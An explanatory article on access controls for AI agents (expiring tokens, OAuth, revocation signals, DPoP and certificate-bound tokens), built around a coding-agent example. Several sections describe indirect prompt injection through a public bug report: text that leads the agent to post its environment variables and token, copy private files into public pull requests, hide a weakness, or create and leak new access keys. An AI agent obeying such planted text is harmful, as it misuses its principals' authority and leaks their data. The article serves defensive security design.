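# Short-lived tokens, hardware-bound credentials and signed identities as access controls for AI agents

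## Credentials, prompt injection and borrowed authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. To act on anything beyond its own machine, such as a code repository or a cloud account, an agent has to log in with a credential. A credential is anything a program presents to a service to prove who it is or what it may do. Unlike older programs, agents read text written by strangers, and that text can change what they do next. An attacker can therefore try to get an agent to hand over its credential or use it on the attacker's behalf.

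Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential works. Hardware-bound keys cannot leave a particular chip or machine, so a thief cannot use them elsewhere. Signed identities let a service verify which agent is calling and for whom. All three controls come from conventional computer security, and they protect far better against the theft of a credential than against the manipulation of an agent that holds one legitimately.

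The rest of this discussion uses the example of a software company's coding agent. The agent reads bug reports ("issues"), which anyone on the internet can post to the company's public tracker. It writes fixes, pushes them to the company's public and private repositories, and calls a cloud service to run tests. A harness, the ordinary software around the model, launches the model, runs its tool calls and can hold its credentials. The agent needs one credential for the code host and another for the cloud service.

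### Passwords, API keys and bearer tokens

A password is a secret that a user and a service share. The user types it, the service checks it against its own record, and a match counts as proof of identity. Programs can use a similar secret, called an API key. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other software. The service generates a long random string as the key, a developer pastes it into the program's configuration, and the program sends it with every request. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to be present when the program logs in. The key usually works until somebody revokes it.

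A bearer token or an API key works for anyone who holds it, without proof that they are its rightful holder. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two by how much access they give. An API key typically opens a service's functions broadly, while a token can carry a scope, which lists the services, actions and resources it permits. People leave both unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, the kinds of file a coding agent opens during ordinary work.

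*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposed design for agent logins that nobody has yet fully built, describes how an agent on a developer's laptop inherits the credentials already there: a login key for remote machines, a personal access token for the code host, a cloud profile, and a token for publishing packages. The developer obtained each of them for personal use, and each gives the agent the same access it gives the developer. A service that receives such a credential cannot tell the agent from the developer, so its logs attribute the agent's actions to the developer. Agent tools still most commonly use long-lived secrets of this kind.

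### One OAuth request, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. It defines four roles. The user, or "resource owner", owns the data. The client is the program that requests access. The issuer, or "authorization server", checks callers and hands out tokens. The service, or "resource server", holds the data and answers requests. In the example, the developer is the user, the harness is the client, and the code host runs both the issuer and the service.

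1. The harness opens the developer's browser at the issuer's address and passes along its own client identifier and the scope it wants, for instance reading issues and writing to two repositories.
2. The developer logs in to the issuer and sees a page that describes the request. The password goes to the issuer alone.
3. If the developer approves, the issuer sends the browser back to the harness with a one-time code.
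4. The harness sends that code straight to the issuer, with proof that it is the same client that began the exchange, and receives an access token in return.
5. The harness attaches the access token to each request it makes. The service checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that its scope covers the request, and then either carries out the request or refuses it.

This is delegation, in which the developer passes some authority to a program that acts for them. It improves on a pasted API key because the developer has seen and approved a scope, and the issuer can set an expiry date. A stranger who intercepts the one-time code still lacks the proof that the issuer requires in step 4. Step 5 is the weak point because it requires no such proof, so anyone who copies the access token can perform it from any computer. Ganesan notes that the newer OAuth 2.1 and the authorization rules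 of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a common interface between agents and their tools) both use these bearer tokens by default.

The same sequence shows the difference between authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who is calling, and the issuer does this for the developer in step 2 and the harness in step 4. Authorization determines whether the caller may do what it asks to do, which the service decides in step 5. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the terms because they correspond to different failures. An authentication failure lets in an impostor, while an authorization failure lets a correctly identified caller do something that nobody entitled to permit it meant to permit.

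Agents make authorization failures more likely because the model takes several steps between the person's request and the action that reaches the service. It plans, retrieves documents, reads the output of earlier tools and writes the arguments of the call. Surapani and colleagues therefore propose that the service establish whose authority the agent is exercising, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. In a paper on enterprise agents, OpenAI similarly advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. The check in step 5 does much less. It only compares the request with the scope, which doesn't record why the agent made the request.

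### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads, and the model follows them. This works because a language model receives the operator's rules, the developer's request, the body of a bug report and the output of the last command as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell commands from material it is only supposed to read. *Cómo desplegar Zero Trust para Agentes IA en Cloudflare (2)* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, bases its whole architecture on this premise and concludes that the model cannot guard its own identity.

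In the example, the attacker posts an issue containing a paragraph addressed to any agent that may process it. The harness fetches the issue and adds it to the model's input. The model treats the paragraph as part of its task and produces a structured tool call, which the harness executes with the company's credentials, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent directly. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* points out that the agent follows the planted instructions with the user's privileges and that the user never sees the attack. "Lethal trifecta" is the programmer Simon Willison's term for a combination that exposes an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. The example agent has all three and would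 be of little use without them.

Better filtering has not solved the problem so far. SC Media cites tests of twelve proposed defences by Nasr and colleagues, in which human attackers who adapted to each defence reached a bypass rate of 100%. It also cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. The article still called the threat mostly theoretical because the best-known examples were research demonstrations. That supports a low estimate of how often such attacks have caused harm, but it is not evidence that they are hard to carry out.

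The underlying weakness is much older than language models. In 1988 Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The attack works without altering the deputy's code or stealing its credential, because the permission belongs to the deputy and applies to whatever it does, no matter who prompted it. If the text of a stranger's issue determines what the agent pushes to the company's repositories, the stranger has in effect gained the right to push.

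Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization. They describe it as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content gets an agent to act with the authority of the human who started the task. They ask designers to trace both how authority passes from one party to the next and where each piece of content came from. Both are necessary for a service like an issue tracker, which the agent has permission to use but which also contains text written by strangers. An ordinary token check verifies the agent's authority without checking the origin of that text.

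### Stealing a credential and steering its holder

An attacker who can inject text into the example agent has two ways to profit from its credentials.

In attack A, the attacker's text makes the agent send out its token. The attacker might use the issue to request a "diagnostic report" that includes the harness's environment variables (settings that programs on a machine can read, where developers often keep secrets) and give a web address to post it to. Once the agent complies, the attacker can use the token to call the code host from any computer. This is credential theft, which means copying a credential to use it without the agent.

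In attack B, the text makes the agent misuse its valid authority by using the token for the attacker. The issue might contain instructions to copy a file from a private repository into a public pull request, which is a proposed change that anyone can read, or to hide a weakness in the next fix. The token never leaves the harness. The code host receives a request from the usual machine, with a valid token, for an action within the token's scope.

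NIST's 2020 zero-trust standard, Special Publication 800-207, drew this distinction before the current generation of agents. According to El lado del mal, its passage on software agents that help run a network warns that an attacker could induce an agent to perform a task the attacker has no privileges for, and separately that an attacker could steal an agent's credentials and impersonate it. The passage adds that agents may face weaker authentication requirements than people do, such as an API key where a human would need several factors.

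Attack A gives the attacker more power than attack B. The attacker can use a stolen token while the agent is switched off, at any speed, and for every action in the token's scope, with no model that might refuse. Attack B works only if the agent is running, reads the text and follows it, and every step passes through a harness that the company controls and can log. A control that stops attack A but not attack B is therefore useful, even though the private file may still leak.

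Attack B can spread beyond the agent if the agent's permissions are too broad, however well the company protects its token. Suppose the agent's cloud token lets it create new access keys. An attacker can then use injected text to make the agent create a key and post it in a public comment. The attacker now has a working credential, even though the original token was never stolen.

Attack B is also harder to notice. *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents* (Abrams, 2026), an article for the network company Akamai, describes an agent that someone tricks into pulling customer records with one tool and emailing them out with another. Identity controls flag nothing because the agent has permission to use both tools and each request is legitimate by itself, even though the combination is harmful. Abrams recommends isolating the environments in which the tools run. That is Akamai's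 line of business, but the diagnosis holds without the product.

### Four attackers

Injected text is one way in among several. Ganesan sets out four adversaries, and the example agent could meet any of them.

| Attacker | How they could steal a credential | How they could misuse the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who writes text the agent reads: issues, documentation, tool output | Persuade the agent to send its token out (attack A) | Persuade the agent to act for them (attack B) |
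| Malicious code on the same machine, with the same user's privileges | Read tokens and key files straight from disk or memory | Ask local software that holds a key to sign requests |
| A hostile server that the agent contacts | Record any bearer token the agent sends and replay it elsewhere | Return text that carries further injected instructions |
| Someone who alters the software image from which the agent's cloud machine starts | Copy credentials as they arrive on the machine | Run their own code under the agent's name |

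These positions matter because a control that stops one attacker may not stop another. Keeping the token out of the model's input protects it from the writer of the malicious issue, who can reach only what the model can reach, but not from a malicious package that reads the harness's files directly. An attacker can also move from one position to another. A coding agent installs software as part of its job, so an attacker who can only write text can get code onto the machine by persuading the agent to install a particular package.

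Ganesan excludes some adversaries: anyone with administrator rights on the developer's machine, anyone who physically attacks the security chip, a compromised identity provider (the system through which a company's staff log in), and a human approver who knowingly approves a harmful action. The exclusion of administrator rights matters most, because intruders routinely try to obtain them and many developers have them on their own laptops.

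### Anthropic's test: impossible or only tedious

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a guide for organisations that deploy agents, which applies the security doctrine of zero trust to those agents. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) sums up the doctrine as trusting nothing, verifying everything and assuming that a breach has already happened. A request from inside an organisation's network therefore gets the same scrutiny as one from outside. The newsletter post *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* quotes the guide's test for choosing controls: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?"

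The idea had appeared the month before in Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026). The post describes defences that work by making an attack tedious, such as extra machines to pass through, rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message. A human attacker may give up, but one who has AI do the tedious work can get through them. Anthropic therefore prefers controls that hold however long an attacker persists, such as hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens and "network paths that do not exist".

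The guide sorts its controls into three tiers, but published accounts disagree on their names. From lowest to highest, Anthropic's announcement lists Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), from a company that sells access-control software, lists Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, as does the compliance vendor Sprinto. Pomerium also quotes a prediction from the guide that the Advanced tier will become the Enterprise standard, so the vendors' names are probably the ones the guide uses.

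In Pomerium's reading of the guide, the three controls belong to different tiers. Short-lived tokens and cryptographic identities are part of Foundation, the minimum for any deployment. Enterprise adds certificates that both ends of a connection use to prove who they are. Advanced adds identities held in security hardware and attestation, a signed statement rooted in hardware about where a key is held or what software a machine is running. Static API keys no longer meet even the Foundation tier. Under the guide, an organisation that only replaces them on a schedule should record that as a known gap.

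The one objection to the test is about cost. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* doubts that AI attackers have unlimited patience, since running a model costs money and its author keeps hitting usage limits. This is a fair point when an attacker must run a model for days to find a way through a network, because friction still raises the attacker's costs. The objection is much weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker writes one issue and the company that owns the agent pays for the computing that processes it.

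A larger difficulty is that whether a control makes an attack impossible depends on the attack and the attacker. A key that cannot leave its chip cannot be copied, but this does nothing to stop attack B. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its announcement, warning that traditional access controls will not prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions. Expiring tokens fit the test awkwardly even against theft. Anthropic lists them as hard barriers, but expiry does not stop a thief who uses a stolen bearer token before it expires.

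## Tokens that expire

An expiring token includes a deadline, after which services refuse it. This limits how long a thief can use a copy, even if nobody notices the theft. How much this helps depends mostly on how soon the company would have noticed the theft anyway, and on what the agent has to do to get its next token.

### A token's life

Suppose the coding agent is about to push a fix to the code host.

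1. The harness proves itself to the issuer, for example with a secret that the two share.
2. The issuer decides what the token will permit and for how long, say write access to two repositories for 15 minutes.
3. The code host checks the token on every request and compares the deadline with its own clock.
4. As the deadline approaches, the harness either asks the issuer for a new token or lets the old one lapse.

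Step 1 can undo the benefit of the other three. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents on the company's own platform that register with an identity provider and then log in with a fixed client name and secret. The resulting tokens may last only minutes, but the secret works until somebody changes it, and anyone who copies it can request new tokens. How long a thief could keep access therefore depends on the longest-lived credential within the thief's reach, which may not be the token.

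OAuth issuers often hand out two tokens. The harness sends the access token to the service with every request, and that token expires soon. The refresh token usually lasts much longer, and the harness sends it only to the issuer, in exchange for a new access token. This keeps the more valuable token away from most places where an attacker might intercept it, so a hostile server that records the agent's requests gets only an access token. But if the harness stores both tokens together, malicious code on the agent's machine can read both, and the access token's short life then gives little protection.

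### Revoking a token before its deadline

Whether a company can cancel an access token early depends on how the service checks it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard for cancelling tokens, describes two common designs. A self-contained token holds everything the service needs, including the scope and the deadline, and the issuer's signature makes it tamper-proof, so the service can check it without contacting anyone. A looked-up token only refers to a record that the issuer keeps, so the service has to ask the issuer about it each time a client presents it.

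A token that services look up with the issuer is easy to revoke, because the issuer changes its record and the next request fails. A revoked self-contained token still has a valid signature and may not have expired, so a service that checks nothing else will keep accepting it until it does. In 2013 no standard existed for an issuer to tell a service that a token had been revoked. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggested that issuers could instead hand out self-contained access tokens that expire quickly, and refuse to refresh them when access should end.

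The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If an issuer does not support revoking access tokens, an agent can keep using its current one until it expires, even if an administrator revokes its refresh token in an emergency. Even an issuer that supports both may need time to apply a revocation across all of its servers.

The standard is also intended for users who log out or uninstall an application, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that it does not generally aim to counter token theft. The client that received the token sends the revocation request, and an attacker may control that client by then. In the February 2026 draft *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes that a security tool or an outside identity provider, rather than the client, ask the issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before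 issuing more. If an agent works under a developer's own account, this would log the developer out as well.

### Signals from the issuer to the service

On 2 September 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, approved the Shared Signals Framework and two companion specifications. They standardize how a token's issuer alerts the services that accept it. The website API Evangelist gives an example of the problem they address. An issuer hands out a token that lasts an hour, and forty minutes later the user loses their job or the credential turns up in a collection of stolen data. OAuth has no mechanism to notify the service of either event.

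The framework handles message delivery, while the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what many of the messages mean, explains Tulshibagwale (2025), who helped write the specifications. According to slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM, a message names the type of event and the person, device or session concerned, and the sender signs it so that the receiver can detect forgeries. The issuer can push the message to the service at once, or the service can poll for it, which adds a delay of up to one polling interval.

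CAEP (OpenID Foundation, 2025) defines a "session revoked" event. If the company shut down the coding agent's session, the issuer would send this event to the code host, which could then refuse a self-contained token that still looked valid. The specification covers "human or robotic users", so its wording does not exclude agents. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) adds use cases for changed credentials and for devices that no longer meet a company's security rules, but it does not require support for all of them.

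A revocation signal helps only if someone discovers the theft, the issuer sends the signal, and the service acts on it. The service also has to keep a list of cancelled sessions and check each request against it, which gives up some of the simplicity of self-contained tokens. Short lifetimes keep the list small because the service can delete an entry once the last token from that session has expired.

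### How much a thief can do before the deadline

A simple formula shows what expiry adds. The formula and the figures that follow are a worked illustration with assumed numbers, not measurements.

Let L be the token's lifetime, and let t be the time between its creation and the theft. The thief then holds a token with L − t left to run. Let D be the time it takes the company to detect the theft, and R the further time until services refuse the token. The thief loses access when the token expires or when the revocation takes effect, whichever comes first:

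**exposure window = min(L − t, D + R)**

A thief who copies an agent's 15-minute token at a random moment has an average of 450 seconds to use it. At 10 calls a second, the thief can make an average of 4,500 calls if the company takes longer than 15 minutes to react. If the agent instead holds a 90-day key and the company revokes it one hour after the theft, the thief can make 36,000 calls. The key's lifetime is 8,640 times as long as the token's, but the thief makes only 8 times as many calls because the company revokes the key early.

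The result changes a great deal with the speed of the company's response.

| Time from theft to effective revocation (D + R) | Average calls with a 15-minute token | Average calls with a 90-day key | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,500 | 3,000 | 1.2-fold |
| 1 hour | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8-fold |
| 1 day | 4,500 | about 859,000 | about 191-fold |
| Never | 4,500 | 38,880,000 | 8,640-fold |

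Expiry therefore helps most when a company is slow to notice theft. The benefit equals the full ratio of the lifetimes only if nobody ever notices. A company that reliably revokes stolen keys within five minutes gains almost nothing by this measure, and could even be worse off. The five-minute row assumes that the code host refuses the short-lived token as soon as the company revokes it. If the token is self-contained and the code host receives no revocation signals, the thief can use it until it expires and averages 4,500 calls, compared with 3,000 with the old-fashioned key.

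The averages also overstate the protection a short-lived token gives, because a theft may not happen at a random moment. If a harness fetches a token at the start of a task and then reads the attacker's issue, the exposed token is almost new, and the thief gets close to the full 15 minutes, or 9,000 calls. Malicious code that stays on the machine can keep its access for longer by copying each replacement token as it arrives.

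Many attacks with a stolen token take so little time that shortening the token's lifetime to minutes doesn't prevent them. Suppose the attacker needs ten seconds, which at the same rate is 100 calls. That could be enough to copy a few private files or, if the token's scope allows it, to create a new access key that outlives the token. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment has at least ten seconds left about 99% of the time. The issuer would have to set a lifetime of less than ten seconds to reliably prevent this attack, and the agent would then spend much of its time fetching tokens.

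A program can send a stolen token across the internet and use it within a second or two. *Zero Trust Isn't Optional Anymore* (Dhanave, 2026) overlooks this when it recommends a token that lasts 300 seconds and claims that such tokens expire before anyone can take and reuse them. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, is more realistic about speed. It points out that an agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can read a table and send it away before monitoring designed around human behaviour reacts.

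If an attacker steals a token and uses it before it expires, only a narrower scope reduces the damage. A token that can read only one repository exposes only that repository, however long it lasts.

### Renewal and the hijacked agent

Agents do not always finish within the life of one token. Deutsche Telekom's *Whitepaper secure AI Agents* reports that agent instances often last less than five minutes, but a coding agent that runs a large test suite may need hours. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that tasks that outlast their first access tokens need a safe way to refresh them.

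A thief who has copied only the access token loses access when it expires, because they have no refresh token and cannot pass the issuer's check. Requiring renewal does not protect against someone who steers the agent itself. In attack B, the model follows instructions from a stranger's issue while the genuine harness renews on schedule with the right refresh token. The issuer receives an ordinary request from a known caller. If renewals are unlimited, even a five-minute token can keep a hijacked agent logged in for as long as the agent runs.

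For this attack, L in the formula must be the longest time the issuer will let the task continue, and t must be the point in the task when the hijacking begins. Halving each token's lifetime makes no difference if the harness renews tokens twice as often.

Two recent designs take this into account. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), an article for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes an issuer that gives each agent a token for one task, which lasts five minutes by default. The agent can renew the token for the same scope or a narrower one, but only a limited number of times, so it can't extend its access indefinitely. The issuer logs every renewal. If the limit were five renewals, a hijacked agent would have access for at most 30 minutes from the start of the task.

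Silverlock gives each task a maximum lifetime that renewing the agent's credential cannot extend, and the credential expires no later than the task ends. At each renewal, the issuer checks the agent's permissions against the maximum it set at the start and leaves out any that a security rule has since removed. An agent that needs broader access has to start a newly authorised task.

The check at renewal matters as much as the limit. Confirming that a refresh token is valid doesn't show whether the agent should still have access. For the coding agent, a more useful check would confirm that the bug is still open, that the developer still has rights to the repository, and that nobody has reported the agent for unusual behaviour. The issuer should get this information from the company's own systems, because a hijacked model could falsify it.

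A maximum token lifetime also stops only one run. If the malicious issue stays in the tracker, the next agent to read it may follow the same instructions with a new token and the full time limit. The company also has to find and remove the text.

South warns that a company must remove a compromised agent's identity from every connected system as well as cancel its current tokens, since an agent that can still log in can collect new credentials. Artis proposes revocation at several levels, from a single token to every token in a chain of delegation, and wants the change to reach all services in under 30 seconds. If a company took an hour to notice a hijacking, detection (D) would then account for over 99% of the delay and revocation (R) for the rest.

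### The figure of 21,666 agent-hours

Artis supports the case for shorter lifetimes with a hypothetical in which 100 agents run at the same time, each finishing its task in 2 minutes but holding a token that lasts 15. At 1,000 cycles a day, he calculates, this leaves 21,666 agent-hours a day in which tokens whose tasks are finished could still be used if stolen.

The article does not show the calculation, but the result follows from its inputs. Each token has 15 − 2 = 13 minutes left when its task ends. Multiplying 13 minutes by 100 agents and 1,000 cycles gives 1,300,000 minutes, or 21,666 hours and 40 minutes.

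The 21,666 hours are the combined unused validity of 100,000 tokens. The figure does not count thefts or estimate how likely one is, and someone who stole one of these tokens could use it for at most 13 minutes after the task ended. Dividing the total by the 24 hours in a day shows that such a company would have about 900 unnecessary tokens live at any moment.

The scenario does not fit into a day, because 1,000 two-minute cycles in a row take more than 33 hours. An agent working without a break can complete only 720 cycles in a day, which lowers the total to 15,600 agent-hours. If the 1,000 cycles are instead the combined work of all 100 agents, the total is about 217 agent-hours. This also assumes that each task gets a new token. An agent that kept one token for several tasks in a row would leave fewer hours unused, but the token would have to grant the access needed for all of them.

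Artis writes that credentials that expire when the task is complete would bring the excess close to zero. But the issuer can't predict when a task will finish, so somebody has to notify it. If tokens instead lasted for his default of five minutes, the same scenario would still leave 5,000 agent-hours of excess. Neither approach protects against theft during the two minutes of work, when the agent needs a valid token and an attacker's text is most likely to reach it.

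### Hardt's objection

Anthropic's test for a control is whether it makes an attack impossible or only tedious. Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, published on 13 June, accepts the test and argues that short-lived bearer tokens fail it. Dick Hardt, who edited the core OAuth 2.0 specification, calls such a token "a throttle" because it reduces the time in which a stolen secret is useful, but the secret still exists and works for whoever holds it. Anthropic's guide advises companies to remove a capability where they can instead of throttling it. Hardt concludes that, by this standard, companies should stop issuing secrets that a thief can use and should have each agent sign its requests with a private key that never leaves the agent.

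Anthropic had already counted expiring tokens among its hard barriers in April, and Dhanave includes them in his summary of the controls that pass the guide's test. Hardt leaves expiring tokens out of his summary of that list, which mentions cryptographic identity, credentials that nobody can extract and missing network paths. He therefore treats what looks like a deliberate choice as an oversight.

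Hardt's post also promotes an alternative, his own AAuth protocol, in which agents sign their requests. The specification, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), was last updated on 25 September and remains an individual proposal without the backing of a standards group. Hardt's interest in AAuth does not make his criticism of bearer tokens wrong. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, also objects that anyone who sees a bearer token can use it. The draft concedes that bearer tokens are simple to implement.

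The best reply to Hardt is an inference from how thefts work, not a published rebuttal. Some thieves use a credential at once, but others find it much later in a log file, a backup or a copied disk, or buy it from the person who stole it. Silverlock describes how credentials that outlive an agent's task remain in memory, logs and environment variables, where an attacker can find them. If a service checks the deadline, no amount of effort will make it accept a 15-minute token from yesterday's log, so the token is useless to both the thief and a buyer. Expiry therefore fully meets Anthropic's standard against delayed use and resale, provided that the thief hasn't also found a refresh token or a client secret.

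Shortening a token's lifetime is also easier to introduce. A service that accepts OAuth tokens already checks when they expire, so a company can often shorten the lifetime by changing a setting at the issuer, though tokens then need renewing more often. AAuth would require services to support a new protocol. Even within OAuth, key-bound tokens, which a service accepts only with a fresh signature, need services that can check those signatures. The coding agent's company controls neither the code host nor the cloud service, so it cannot adopt a protocol that they do not support.

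Hardt is right about immediate use. Even "tedious" overstates the obstacle in that case, because a thief who uses a token within seconds may not notice the deadline. Anthropic's wording in April was accurate as far as it went, because an expiring token does stop an attacker who waits too long to use it. But expiry gives no protection against a quick attacker, and software that searches stolen data for credentials can try each one as soon as it finds it.

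## Tokens tied to a private key

A key-bound token works only with a fresh signature from a private key that the harness never has to share, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it, even before it expires. How well this protects an agent depends on where the harness stores the key.

### Signatures and thumbprints

A public-key signature relies on two keys that a program generates together. The program keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. It combines a message with the private key to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public key, or to produce a valid signature without the private key. A caller can therefore prove that it holds the private key without revealing it.

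To tie a token to a private key, the issuer writes a hash of the matching public key, called its thumbprint, into the token. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a standard algorithm computes from any data. The issuer also signs the token, which stops a thief from substituting a different thumbprint. A service that receives the token requires a signature made with the private key, which a thief who has copied only the token cannot produce.

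### One request with DPoP

RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), is a standard that defines a way to tie tokens to a private key using ordinary web requests. Suppose the coding agent has fixed a bug and wants to open a pull request in the company's `shop` repository.

1. The harness generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It asks the issuer for a token and attaches a proof, a small signed document that includes the public key. The signature shows that the harness holds the matching private key.
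3. The issuer ties the access token to the key's thumbprint and labels the token "DPoP" in its response. If the label is "Bearer", the token has no such protection, and a harness that needs it must discard the response.
4. The harness writes and signs a new proof for the pull request, and sends it in a header alongside the token.
5. The code host checks the token and the proof.

Besides the public key, the proof in step 4 contains five pieces of information. The random-looking values below are shortened from the standard's example.

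| Part of the proof | Sample value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Method | `POST` | Using a proof for reading to write something |
| Address, without query parameters | `code-host.example/shop/pulls` | Using the proof at another service or another address |
| Time of creation | `1562262618` (seconds since the start of 1970) | Using the proof much later |
| Unique number | `e1j3V_bK…` | Using the same proof twice |
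| Hash of the access token | `fUHyO2r2…` | Using the proof with a different token |

The token hash matters when one harness holds tokens for several developers and signs for all of them with the same key. Without the hash, an attacker who captured a proof made for one developer's token could attach it to another's.

The code host then makes the following checks. The standard lists them in roughly this order but allows any order.

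1. The request contains exactly one proof, with all the required fields and a label that marks it as a DPoP proof. The label stops an attacker from passing off a document that the harness signed for some other purpose.
2. The proof uses a public-key signature algorithm that the code host accepts.
3. The signature is valid for the public key in the proof.
4. The method and address in the proof match those of the request.
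5. If the code host has supplied a value for the harness to include, the proof contains it.
6. The time of creation falls within the accepted window.
7. The token hash in the proof matches the token in the request.
8. The thumbprint of the public key in the proof matches the thumbprint tied to the token.

The code host also checks the token's expiry and scope, as it would for a bearer token. A thief with a copied token can generate a new key pair and sign a proof that passes the first seven checks, but it fails the eighth because the thief's key has a different thumbprint. Finding another key with the same thumbprint is computationally infeasible.

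The eighth check protects the token only at services that perform it. Fett and colleagues warn that an older service without DPoP support will probably accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token, because services following the relevant standards ignore token fields they do not recognise. This makes it easier to upgrade services one at a time, but a thief can still use the token at any service that has not yet upgraded. A service that supports both bearer and key-bound tokens must refuse a key-bound token that arrives without a proof.

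The issuer must tie a refresh token to the harness's key only if the harness has no login of its own at the issuer. When the harness has a login, such as the fixed client secret in Red Hat's design, the issuer relies on that instead. A thief who copied both the refresh token and the client secret could request a new access token tied to the thief's own key.

### Certificates and HTTP Message Signatures

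RFC 8705 describes how to tie a token to a certificate, a signed document that links a public key to a name. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the harness presents one too and signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The issuer puts the thumbprint of the harness's certificate in the token. The code host compares it with the thumbprint of the certificate presented on the connection and refuses the token if they differ.

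The harness signs once per connection, so it needs no separate proof for each request. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that methods built into TLS can protect message content and prevent replay better than DPoP does. They designed DPoP for cases where those methods are unavailable or awkward, such as in web browsers, which handle client certificates poorly. Mutual TLS is also awkward when a load balancer ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches the service, because the load balancer then has to pass on the certificate's details and the service has to trust that they are accurate.

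HTTP Message Signatures, defined in RFC 9421, let the sender choose which parts of a request to sign. The harness lists those parts in one header and puts the signature in another. The code host rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature against it. To cover the body, the harness adds a header containing the body's hash and signs that header. The code host must then hash the body it received and compare the two hashes. The standard defines only how to sign, so the issuer and the service still need a rule that ties a token to a key. Websites can use the same format to recognise automated visitors.

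| | DPoP | Certificate-bound token | HTTP Message Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the harness signs | Every request | Once per connection | Every request |
| Method and address | Signed | Unsigned, but TLS protects them in transit | Signed if the sender includes them |
| Query parameters | Unsigned | Unsigned, but TLS protects them in transit | Signed if the sender includes them |
| Body | Unsigned | Unsigned, but TLS protects it in transit | Signed if the sender includes its hash |
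| Link to the token | Proof contains the token's hash, and the token is tied to the key | Token is tied to the certificate | Signed if the sender includes the token's header |

A DPoP proof doesn't cover the query parameters (the part of an address after a question mark) or the body, which often determine what a request does. In the pull-request example, the body names the branch and contains the description that readers will see. A component that changed the branch after the harness had signed could publish different code with the same valid proof. Tool calls over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are even more exposed, because an MCP client sends them as `POST` requests to a single address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. The proofs for reading an issue and for deleting a repository could therefore differ only in their time and unique number.

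Fett and colleagues deliberately left part of the request unsigned. Software along the way may rewrite parts of a web request in harmless ways, so the two sides would have to agree on a standard form before they could sign everything. DPoP must run over an encrypted connection, which already protects the request from strangers on the network. The remaining danger comes from components that see the request unencrypted, such as a harness plug-in that edits requests before they leave, or a company proxy that decrypts traffic to inspect it.

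A signature over the whole body would detect a change made by the proxy but could miss one made by the plug-in, which might alter the request before the harness signs it. Silverlock therefore recommends that the harness build the complete request, including the resource, the recipient and every argument that affects scope, and then freeze it. The harness checks the frozen version against the task's permissions, then signs and sends exactly that version. This prevents any component from altering the request between the permission check and the signature.

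### Replay and nonces

A thief without the private key may still capture a token and a finished proof, for instance from a log that records every header, and send them again, which is called replay. A proof works only for its own method and address, so one recorded by a hostile server is useless at the code host. At its original address, it works until the server's acceptance window closes, preferably within seconds or minutes under the standard. The proof does not cover the request body, so the thief can replace it. For example, a captured proof for opening a pull request in `shop` can be used to open a different pull request there.

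The code host can prevent this by storing each unique number until its window closes and rejecting any repeat. With a 60-second window and 1,000 requests a second, it would have to store 60,000 numbers, which is easy for one server. But a large service may have many servers behind one address, and if they do not share a list, the thief can send the copy to a server that has not seen the original. Storing the numbers also does not help if the thief's copy arrives first.

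An attacker who briefly controls the client can prepare proofs in advance, because the harness sets each proof's creation time. Malicious code can have the key sign proofs dated in the future and send them out with the token. With a one-hour token and a one-minute window, 60 proofs dated a minute apart would allow one request a minute for the whole hour, even with the agent switched off, and a larger batch would allow more. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls.

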